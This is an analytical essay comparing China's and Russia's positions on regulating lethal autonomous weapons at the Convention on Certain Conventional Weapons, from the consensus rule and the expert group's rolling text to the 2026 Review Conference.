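# China and Russia on the regulation of autonomous weapons at the CCW

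## The Convention, its expert group and the consensus rule

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties, including China and Russia. The two are partners and call their approaches close, but their positions on a new treaty differ. China says it would support a ban on a narrow class of these weapons and, once conditions are ripe, binding law, while Russia holds that existing law is enough. Russia has voted against UN General Assembly resolutions on the subject, and China, at least through 2025, has abstained.

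Russia and China both spoke at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine-made transcript. The Russian delegate saw no convincing argument for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions" and spoke of the weapons' "big advantages". Shortly afterwards, the Chinese delegate supported "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention". They hardly differed on procedure, as both wanted the talks to continue in the CCW under a mandate acceptable to everyone.

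### The weapons and the law that already covers them

Suppose an army sends a drone over a valley to destroy tanks. If a pilot watches the video feed and gives the order to strike, the drone is a remotely controlled weapon. If the drone's software matches the camera image against stored patterns, selects one vehicle and dives at it without anyone confirming the choice, the drone is an autonomous weapon in the sense that concerns the CCW. Such weapons already exist, and *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) mentions reports of civilian deaths linked to their use in Ukraine.

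States have not agreed on a legal definition. The *Overview of the issue of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) broadly describes them as weapons that "incorporate autonomy to select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The CCW expert group's draft of December 2025, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), is more precise. It describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still fits this description if a human set the parameters of the target, for example by programming a drone to attack tanks in a particular valley. The wording is meant for the talks and is not binding, but it matters because it determines how many weapons any rule could cover. A state can also narrow a ban by adding conditions,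 as China does by limiting its ban to weapons with five characteristics at once.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the body of rules on the conduct of war, already governs what the army may do with its drone. The principle of distinction requires the attacker to attack only combatants and military objectives, so a tractor must not be mistaken for a tank. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, which can mean calling off the strike.

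Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, reported for Reuters that the parties agree that all of this applies to LAWS. They disagree on whether it is enough. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group from 2024 to 2026, told her that some states see a gap in accountability because IHL places its obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the expert group has been divided from the beginning over whether existing law is adequate.

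The usual proposal for new rules is the two-tier approach. The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with IHL. The second would allow the rest under conditions, such as limits on the kinds of target or on the area and duration of operation. The approach leaves open where the line between the tiers runs and whether states should put the rules in a treaty or only in a political declaration.

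### How the CCW makes law, and how one state can stop it

The CCW is a framework convention whose general provisions ban almost nothing. The rules on specific weapons are in five attached protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A CCW treaty on autonomous weapons would become the sixth protocol. UNODA points out that the parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them. Supporters of a ban on some autonomous weapons therefore have a precedent within the CCW, though a laser built to blind is much easier to define than autonomy.

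Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) sets out the procedure for adding a protocol. Any party may propose one. If a majority of the parties agree, and they number at least eighteen, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference. Once the conference has adopted a protocol, each state decides whether to join, and the protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented.

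These rules look fairly permissive except at the adoption stage, where each party has a veto. The veto rests on the parties' practice of adopting nothing to which one of them formally objects. The word "consensus" does not occur in the treaty, and under Article 8, states adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention". The *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) did not settle the matter either, since the rule on decision-making only refers back to Article 8.

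*Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, by two UN disarmament officials (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), explains that consensus exists when no state formally objects, and that asking for a vote counts as an objection. A state that dislikes the text can still let the decision pass and put its reservations on record. The arrangement has kept militarily significant states in the negotiations, but it also gives each of them a "de facto" veto.

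Russia can use this veto to stop the CCW from adopting a protocol on autonomous weapons, even for states that want one. It would not need the veto just to avoid being bound itself, because protocols are optional and it could decline to join.

The consensus rule can also hide a state's opposition, which matters when comparing two states. Ebo and Prizeman observe that in the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva forum, states can "hide behind" the one delegation that breaks consensus, so opposition looks more isolated than it is. The same could happen in the CCW. A state that is content to see a proposal fail need not object if another already has, so its silence in Geneva is weak evidence of support.

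The consensus rule applies to procedure as well as substance. In *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, Varella (2024) reports that Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for that year's annual meeting only if the parties restricted the participation of observers. The parties met informally instead. Varella writes for a campaigning organisation and her language is sharp, but Russia has itself stated a similar condition on the record. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the expert group's last session, the Russian delegate accepted the rules on the understanding that non-governmental organisations would take part on agreed terms. The delegate said Russia would regard the decision as void if they levelled accusations at states parties.

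Three kinds of meeting share the work:

- The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts and recommends. All parties are members, and other states, international organisations, campaigners and academics may attend. Despite the name, it is a gathering of government delegations, and it cannot make law.
- The annual Meeting of High Contracting Parties (the treaty's term for its member states) decides on dates, money and the GGE's mandate.
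- A review conference, held every five years, examines the whole Convention and considers proposals for new protocols.

In 2025 the regional groups could not find a chair for the annual meeting until October. The parties then cut the meeting to one day, dropped the general debate and took only the administrative decisions they needed for 2026, as the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) records.

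### From informal meetings to the rolling text

According to UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*, the parties decided in 2013 to take up the subject and held informal meetings of experts in 2014 under a French chair and in 2015 and 2016 under a German one. At the Fifth Review Conference, in December 2016, they created the GGE, which first met in 2017. Its modest task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", according to the mandate as quoted in *Convergence* (2019), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX.

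The group's first result was a set of guiding principles. It agreed on ten in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019, and the parties endorsed all eleven that November. The principles state that IHL continues to apply fully to all weapons systems, that human responsibility "must be retained since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue. They are not binding, and both sides of the treaty debate can use them. Supporters of a treaty can build on the principle of human responsibility, while a government that wants no treaty can point out that the parties have already affirmed that IHL applies.

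After that the talks slowed. The group produced no report in 2020 because of the pandemic. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) describes how a few countries used the consensus rule at the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, to prevent progress on autonomous weapons and incendiary weapons.

In November 2023 the annual meeting gave the GGE a new mandate to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The final phrase made agreement possible because the instrument could be a binding protocol or a political declaration, so a state could help to write the elements without conceding that they belonged in a treaty. The group was to meet for ten days a year and report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026, preferably finishing before the end of 2025. In den Bosch noted in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution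 79/62*, a briefing from the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament, that the group had never had a three-year mandate before.

Campaigners at Reaching Critical Will dismissed the "heavily caveated words" in *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* as giving only an illusion of movement towards negotiations. Whether a mandate is a negotiating one is a recurring issue in these talks. Under a negotiating mandate, the parties instruct a group to produce the text of an agreement. The 2023 mandate contained no such instruction. In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a negotiating mandate, which Løvold reports provided for twenty-five days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol at the end. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Seventh Review Conference ended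 without a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, so the critics read the 2023 mandate correctly on this point.

During the group's second session of 2024, In den Bosch put forward a "rolling text", a set of draft elements that he assembled from states' proposals and revised after each round of comments. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version of 26 November 2024, partial revisions in March 2025, a new full version on 12 May and more changes in September. Further versions followed in December 2025 and June 2026. The drafts covered the description of the weapons, the application of IHL, possible prohibitions and restrictions, and accountability. They also introduced the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to describe what a user must retain over a system. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a final version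 by consensus, but it had still not decided what sort of instrument the text was for.

*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by the monitoring group Automated Decision Research, counted 76 states that had backed negotiations based on the text as it stood before the final session's changes. Seventy of them were among the CCW's 128 parties, but a majority is not enough under the consensus rule.

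### The General Assembly as the rival route

In the UN General Assembly, unlike in the CCW, a majority can decide. Each member state has one vote, and none has a veto. Disarmament resolutions go first to the Assembly's First Committee, where voting is routine. At the 2025 session, 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted went to a vote, by Ebo and Prizeman's count, and members voted on separate paragraphs 160 times. The record shows how each state voted, so a delegation cannot conceal its position behind another state's objection. Delegations can also explain their votes, including abstentions.

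The drawback is that General Assembly resolutions are generally only recommendations. In the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, members called on the CCW's parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, but the parties were not obliged to comply.

But the Assembly can do more than urge states to act, which makes it a rival forum. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a negotiating conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. For the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Assembly convened a conference whose rules permitted voting, and in 2017 the participants adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. Neither vote bound states that chose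 not to join the treaty. No nuclear-weapon state took part in the 2017 negotiation, which illustrates the standard objection that majority voting can produce a treaty without the countries whose weapons matter most.

Governments have also taken arms negotiations outside the UN. After the CCW's parties failed to agree on comprehensive measures against anti-personnel mines, Canada hosted a conference that helped to start a separate treaty process. Delays over cluster munitions later led like-minded states to start another under Norwegian leadership. In den Bosch told Le Poidevin in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty on autonomous weapons if the CCW's parties could not agree.

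## What each state would prohibit

China has supported a ban of some kind since 2016, but its later papers limit it to a very small class of weapons. Russia has defined LAWS but has not proposed banning any of them.

### China's papers of 2016 and 2018

In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), China doubted that LAWS could tell soldiers from civilians, considered them incapable of proportionate decisions, and expected that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for their use. It also objected that existing legal reviews of new weapons vary from state to state and are not binding. It therefore supported a binding protocol on how states use LAWS, modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers.

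The CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons is a precedent for banning a weapon early, but its limits suit a state with a large weapons programme. Article 1 forbids the parties to use lasers designed to blind people permanently, or to transfer them to anyone. The protocol does not forbid developing or producing them.

China's next paper came out in April 2018. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, noted that China no longer supported a protocol, as it had in its first paper, and now asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". The new paper also added a definition with five characteristics, which excluded most of the weapons that other delegations had in mind. A few days later, on 13 April, the delegation announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully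 autonomous lethal weapons.

When campaigners asked what the announcement covered, the delegation answered that China supported a ban on use but not on development or production, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018). Human Rights Watch (2018) gave the same account in a statement published on the day of the announcement. The campaign still added China to its list of countries calling for a ban, which rose to 26 that week. The list did not distinguish China's position from that of Austria, which joined the same week and wanted to start negotiating a treaty that year. Kania notes that on the day of the announcement the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, which a ban on use alone would have allowed.

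### Five characteristics at once

China developed the definition into a proposal in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). It divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. This is China's version of the two-tier approach. An unacceptable weapon has these characteristics:

- **Lethality:** it carries "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means".
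- **Autonomy:** there is an "absence of human intervention and control" from the start of a task to its end.
- **Impossibility of termination:** "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation".
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it will "execute the mission of killing and maiming regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- **Evolution:** through interaction with its environment it can "learn autonomously, expand its functions and capabilities in a degree exceeding human expectations".

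China proposes a legal instrument, again following the blinding-laser example, for weapons "with all of the five characteristics". A weapon that lacks any one of them would fall outside the ban. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the ban by fitting an off switch, freezing the software before launch so that the weapon cannot learn, or programming it to attack only things that look like tanks. China also describes the list as "not limited to" these five, so negotiators could add a sixth condition and narrow the ban further.

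If the ban covers only use, the fourth characteristic limits it to something IHL already forbids, since an army that released a weapon to kill regardless of target would be violating the principle of distinction. Such a ban could still be worth having, because a treaty can remove doubt and stigmatise a weapon, but it would take away very few of the options a law-abiding army has now.

The fifth is hard to apply because China does not specify whether the programmer's or the commander's expectations count, or how far a system must exceed them. China acknowledges part of the difficulty by encouraging "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution".

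Chinese officers have used a much broader concept. Kania cites a 2011 People's Liberation Army dictionary that defines an artificially intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A weapon that distinguishes its targets cannot be indiscriminate in the sense of the fourth characteristic, so the weapon the dictionary defines falls outside the diplomats' proposed ban. The dictionary is old and served a different purpose, and Kania cautions that military thinking has changed since.

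### What a ban on use leaves open

A state bound only by a ban on use could still research, build, test and store the forbidden weapon, and could sell it unless the treaty also banned transfer. Its rivals would know about the stockpile and have reason to build their own. A ban on development or production would apply earlier, but inspectors would have trouble enforcing it because much of what makes a weapon autonomous is software, and civilian drones use similar software.

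China's 2022 working paper leaves it unclear whether China still wants to ban only use. It refers to an instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems", without the words "the use of", which the delegation had stressed in 2018. Taken literally, that could cover production and stockpiling. But the paper does not mention either in connection with the ban or withdraw the earlier limitation, and the precedent it cites does not ban production. It asks countries only to "enhance self-restraint" in research and development. The safest reading is that China broadened its wording but did not commit to banning more than use.

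China's later statements fit that reading. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), China called for restraint in developing AI weapons and said states must still reach consensus on several matters, including the scope of regulation, before they negotiate binding law.

### Russia's definition

Russia, like China, first objects that states have not agreed on what LAWS are. In *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), a paper for the expert group, Russia maintained that no LAWS were yet in operation and that the group could discuss only future weapons with advanced AI. It wanted to exclude existing military systems, however automated, and opposed discussing drones in this context because they are among those systems.

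The paper also quotes a working definition from the Russian Defence Ministry, which excludes munitions and covers unmanned equipment that performs military tasks autonomously, under remote control or by a mixture of the two. The definition in Russia's submission to the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report still excluded munitions but no longer covered remote control. It described a lethal autonomous weapons system as "a fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance", intended for combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator".

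Russia's definition covers only weapons "other than ordnance". Many of the weapons that worry campaigners are flying warheads, which destroy themselves along with the target, so a government could class all of them as ordnance and keep them out of the discussion. In other respects Russia's definition is wider than China's banned class, because it covers weapons whether or not they are indiscriminate, unstoppable or capable of learning. It would include an unmanned tank that completed a mission without an operator.

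Russia does not propose to prohibit or restrict the weapons that meet its definition. It uses the definition to set the subject for discussion, and in the same submission it saw no convincing reasons for immediate restrictions or bans. It also warned against dividing the weapons into "bad" and "good" according to the political preferences of a group of states. China's division into unacceptable and acceptable weapons looks much like the one Russia warned against, although Russia did not mention China. In a statement to the General Assembly's First Committee that November, published as the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), Russia opposed "any artificial prohibitions on the development and use of such systems" and on the technologies behind them. Russia therefore rejects even the ban on use that China accepts.

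In a June paper on military AI in general, the Russian Federation (2026) repeated that talks on restrictions and prohibitions were premature until states had agreed on a basic vocabulary. States have since agreed on some of that vocabulary. Russia had long objected to defining LAWS through functions alone, because a definition based on a weapon's ability to find and hit a target would include existing systems. The expert group still built the rolling text of December 2025 around such functions, but provisionally. Russia then joined the consensus on the final text of September 2026, which also characterises the weapons. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

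### Human control

China and Russia both insist on human control, but both have rejected the best-known phrase for it, "meaningful human control". In 2016 China called the phrase vague and asked for a strict definition of the human role. Russia considered it unrelated to law and likely only to politicise the talks.

China and Russia differ over what human control requires. For China, an acceptable weapon must be "always under human control", and people must be able to suspend it "at any time". The Chinese Foreign Ministry used slightly softer wording in a position paper on military AI, asking states to make "efforts" to ensure that humans can suspend a weapon. China's condition prohibits a weapon that nobody can suspend, but permits one that chooses and attacks targets by itself while a supervisor watches.

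China's armed forces have their own reasons to want such a limit. Kania argues that their centralised command culture makes them reluctant to give even human subordinates much autonomy. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026), a study of Chinese official, military and academic writing, identifies "the primacy of Party-led human control" as one of three defining principles. This evidence suggests that the limit would constrain China less than it might constrain a military willing to let its weapons operate without human control.

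Russia's requirement is looser. The 2024 submission says that a human operator "or the upper-level control system" should be able to intervene and change how the weapon operates, or deactivate it completely. Including the control system appears to allow one machine to supervise another. Russia adds that each state should choose its own forms of control and that these need not involve direct control. Its list of options includes intervention and deactivation, but also limits on the types of target, limits on the area and duration of operation, more reliable components, tests in realistic conditions, trained operators, and supervision of production and disposal. Several of these measures are complete before the weapon leaves its base, so a weapon could count as controlled because its makers had tested it well, even if nobody could influence it in flight.

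In 2018 Russia argued that people set a machine's targeting functions through its algorithms, so a human is always behind the system, and the officer who orders its use bears responsibility. In its 2024 submission, Russia said it expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm caused by an operator's mistakes, mental or physical state, and "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". Supporters of human control usually cite a soldier's moral attitudes as a reason to keep a human involved. Russia did not change its position with the consensus of September 2026. Its delegate told the United Nations meeting that month that states should decide on the forms and methods of control.

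### Three test cases

The three hypothetical weapons below show how the two positions differ. The verdicts come from applying the two governments' papers, and neither government has issued them itself.

The first is a loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area, picks a target and dives into it. Its operator can recall it until the last moment. The second cannot be recalled after launch but attacks only one type of target, such as air-defence radars. The third is an armed swarm that keeps learning during its mission and that nobody can stop.

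| | Recallable loitering munition | Non-recallable weapon for one target type | Unstoppable learning swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention or control | No | Yes | Yes |
| Impossible to terminate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | Depends on its targeting |
| Evolution beyond expectations | No | No | Depends on what it learns |
| **Would China prohibit it?** | No | No | Only if all five hold |
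| **Would Russia prohibit it?** | No | No | No |

Neither China nor Russia would have to prohibit the recallable munition. China could accept it under regulation if its users complied with IHL, and Russia could classify it as ordnance and exclude it from the discussion.

The radar-hunting weapon fits neither of China's two categories. It is not "unacceptable", because it neither kills indiscriminately nor learns, but it is not "acceptable" either, because nobody can suspend it. China's paper gives no rule for weapons in between. Russia's definition excludes the weapon if it is a munition. If it is a reusable aircraft, its restriction to radars can itself count as a form of human control.

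The swarm comes closest to what most people imagine as a killer robot, but China would not necessarily ban it. If the swarm reliably attacked only enemy soldiers, it would lack the fourth characteristic and fall outside the ban, however unpredictable it had become in other ways. If it killed everyone in its path and learned more than its makers expected, China would prohibit at least its use. Russia would agree that such use was illegal, since its own papers rule out indiscriminate attacks, but it would see no need for a special prohibition. The swarm would also fail Russia's standard that someone or something should be able to deactivate a weapon, though Russia leaves it to each state to apply that standard.

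### Does China's ban exclude almost everything?

Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China's cumulative test draws "a remarkably narrow line" and leaves out a wide range of emerging weapons, many of which China is developing. Such weapons may still fail to distinguish civilians from combatants or to assess proportionality, especially in cluttered surroundings. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign when a system has substantial autonomy but retains some "appropriate" human involvement. Mako adds that China had not changed the test through the 2025 sessions.

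He does not review individual Chinese weapons programmes, so his claim about what China is developing rests on general knowledge of its military ambitions. His claim about the definition does not depend on such evidence, because it follows from the requirement that a weapon have all five characteristics.

Chinese diplomats disagree that the definition is narrow. *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) judges the threshold "extremely high", but the delegates interviewed for it expected rapid progress to produce weapons with no human oversight soon, especially in the United States (quoted in a forum post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*). Their answer covers only one of the five conditions, the lack of human oversight. Such weapons may well be close, but an army has little reason to want one that also kills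 regardless of target.

A better reply is that the ban is only half of China's proposal. China would also regulate all the systems it considers acceptable, requiring that humans be able to suspend them at any time. Written into a treaty, that condition would rule out the radar-hunting weapon and a discriminating swarm that cannot be stopped, neither of which the ban covers. Together, the two halves would restrict far more than Mako's criticism of the ban suggests, and more than anything Russia has offered.

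But China has not proposed to write the condition into a treaty. Under its 2022 paper, countries "should decide on their own specific measures" for acceptable weapons according to their national situation, and the international community could begin with ethical norms. Mako himself finds that this second tier leaves considerable room for autonomy under light supervision, and that China reveals very little about how it reviews its own weapons. In 2016, China dismissed national weapons reviews as a solution because they differ between states and bind no one. The same objection applies to the national regulation it now proposes, and on this point its position is close to Russia's.

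## Whether new law is needed

China and Russia would both leave most decisions about autonomous weapons to national governments, but they disagree on whether states should also write new international law. Russia opposes new law for reasons that would apply even if states defined the weapons well. China thinks states should eventually write new law, but not yet.

### Russia's case for existing law

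Russia set out its argument in a November 2024 statement, published by its Foreign Ministry, explaining its vote against a General Assembly resolution on LAWS. The argument starts from the premise that international law, including IHL, applies fully to these weapons. All CCW parties accept this, but supporters of a treaty think it settles very little. IHL does not specify how long a drone may search on its own, how large an area it may search, or how well the commander must understand its software.

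Russia maintains that the general rules are sufficient and that IHL "does not need to be modernized or adapted" to suit LAWS. Austria raised the main objection at the September 2026 preparatory meeting. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate asked for legal clarity and warned that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. Russia had said in 2024 that states should carry out their existing obligations fully and in good faith. This does not meet Austria's objection, because Russia would also let each state decide the forms of human control.

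The CCW's history also counts against the premise that new rules are unnecessary where IHL already applies. IHL applied to mines and lasers before the parties wrote protocols on them, so Russia needs a reason to treat autonomous weapons differently.

One possible argument against new law is that autonomous weapons are useful. Russia says they can show "much greater effectiveness than human operators" and make errors less likely. Its statement gives no data, though the claim is plausible for some weapons and tasks. The objection is that accuracy is not all that matters. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. A weapon could make fewer mistakes on average than a human gunner and still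 fall into the second group if nobody could tell in advance where it would fail.

Russia replies that the debate is one-sided, with too much attention to "challenges" and "concerns" and too little to advantages. That is a fair objection to a ban on all autonomous weapons, but a much weaker one to the two-tier approach, which would leave accurate and controllable weapons legal.

Russia also denies that the principles of humanity, public conscience and human rights law "alone" can justify restrictions on a type of weapon. The first two come from the Martens clause, a provision dating from 1899 that protects people in cases no treaty covers. The CCW's preamble includes a version of it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, is among those who say accurate weapons are not enough. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the Review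 Conference, it warned states to act now "to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force". Supporters of a treaty also argue that some of these weapons could not comply with IHL, and Russia's objection does not address that argument.

Russia concludes that states should accept neither "artificial prohibitions" nor "artificial deadlines". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, argued for deadlines in November 2026, saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The lack of a deadline favours states that want no treaty, because they lose nothing if the talks go on indefinitely.

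### China's "mature conditions"

In October 2025 China told the First Committee that it "supports the negotiation of an international legally binding instrument when the conditions are mature". According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's text, states should first seek consensus on working characterisations of the weapons and on the scope of regulation. China therefore accepts a legally binding instrument in principle, while Russia rejects one. China's objection would lapse if states met its condition, but agreement on a definition would not affect Russia's main argument.

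There is a reasonable case for the condition that a definition come first. China's proposed ban would cover almost nothing, while a definition based on finding and attacking targets would cover weapons that armies already use. A government cannot estimate what its forces would have to give up under a treaty until it knows which kind of definition the negotiators intend.

States normally settle definitions and scope during a negotiation, so China is asking them to agree on much of the treaty before negotiations begin. It has not said how to tell when conditions are mature. Because the GGE works by consensus, China can also block the agreement it says must come before negotiations.

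Automated Decision Research reports that in September 2025 Brazil told the GGE, on behalf of 42 countries, that the rolling text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and that they were ready to begin. In an October working paper for the CCW's annual meeting that November, China (2025) wanted the group to continue its discussions under the existing mandate and make substantive progress as early as possible. It also wanted the Review Conference to "decide on the way forward", a phrase compatible with almost any mandate.

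### The September report

The report that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026 gave China much of what it had asked for. The group agreed on a characterisation of LAWS, which In den Bosch said ensured "a common understanding of what we are addressing" when presenting the report to the preparatory meeting. The group also agreed on measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life.

The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so any state could reopen them. It left the conference to decide, again by consensus, what form further work would take.

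In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result", but Austria's delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute. According to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which retells a Washington Post investigation, American and Russian representatives removed safeguards, including provisions on ethics and oversight. The Post relied on documents and on three people familiar with the talks. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still judged the final text a sufficient foundation for negotiations, though the text did not reflect all the progress the group had made.

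The three governments drew different conclusions from the same report at the preparatory meeting. Austria said "another deliberative mandate" would resolve nothing and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia said its position "remains unchanged" and that the group should "remain a forum for discussions". China welcomed the report and hoped the Review Conference would reach a "mutually acceptable mandate" through "consensus-based negotiations", meaning negotiations over the mandate itself. It did not say whether conditions for a treaty were now mature, though the meeting was a natural occasion to do so.

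### The Seventh Review Conference

On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on new protocols, circulated a draft mandate. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold 2026) reports that the mandate provided for fifteen days of negotiation in 2027 and fifteen in 2028, ending with a draft protocol. This allowed a year more than the seven-state proposal made earlier that month. The United States and Russia had indicated that they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

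Before the delegates could discuss the draft, Russia raised a procedural dispute. On 12 and 13 November, two annual meetings on existing CCW protocols ended without adopting their agendas. According to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), Russia would agree to proceed only if observers spoke in a single segment at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained of a breach, the whole segment would have to stop. The conditions applied to all observer organisations, but Russia's target was the European Union, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers said.

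The United States also objected to them, so its agreement with Russia did not extend to procedure. When the Review Conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked adoption of the agenda as well, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

Once the conference turned to the mandate, a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. Partway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding law (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The drafting then moved steadily away from what these states wanted. Løvold (2026) reconstructs the changes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The meetings were closed, and Løvold publishes with Lex International, an advocacy group that was critical of the result, so the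 account of who objected to what is less certain than the wording of the drafts.

| When | What the group would do | What it would produce | What the text would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 | Left to the negotiators |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Mainly clarification or codification of existing law, with new rules "where necessary" |
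| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" | Existing law, measures to implement it, and further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Still under discussion | A "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" | Still under discussion |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument" | "Prohibitions and restrictions" |
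| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" | Not specified |

Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" in the two o'clock draft. The phrase closely matches the title of the treaty under which the delegates were meeting, the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons. According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation said Moscow had not authorized the delegation to agree to any negotiations.

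Russia's refusal goes further than its legal argument requires. By Thursday the draft described a text that would mostly clarify or codify existing IHL. If IHL is sufficient, a protocol restating it would impose few new obligations on Russia. Russia might answer that codification would fix one interpretation where states now have several, or that negotiators would go on to add new rules. Both worries are understandable, but they are reasons to keep national discretion, and they don't show that existing law is adequate.

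The loss of "protocol" probably matters more than the loss of "negotiate". In UN practice, to "elaborate" a text can mean to draft a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding one. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, while the CCW's new mandate specifies only an instrument, which could be a set of voluntary guidelines.

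The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), reports that the conference left it to the expert group to recommend whether any rules should be legally binding. Russia will also have a veto in that group.

Russia did make some concessions. In September it had wanted a forum for discussions, and in 2024 it had opposed deadlines. It now has to take part in drafting an instrument due by 2028, whereas the 2023 mandate covered only "elements" of one. The deleted content may also return. According to the Chinese-language service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, the conference president expected the group's next phase to clarify which weapons states should prohibit under IHL and which they could regulate instead (俄羅斯衛星通訊社, *各國同意兩年內制定監管致命自主武器協議*, 2026), which is essentially the two-tier approach.

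The United States shares responsibility for the result. Løvold describes both the United States and Russia weakening the text during the week, and activists quoted by ABC News blamed both. Stop Killer Robots told Edwards that only about a dozen states, including the United States, Israel and Russia, opposed binding law. But in the accounts of the final night, Russia made the last objections, and it is unclear whether the United States would have accepted the word "negotiate" if Russia had.

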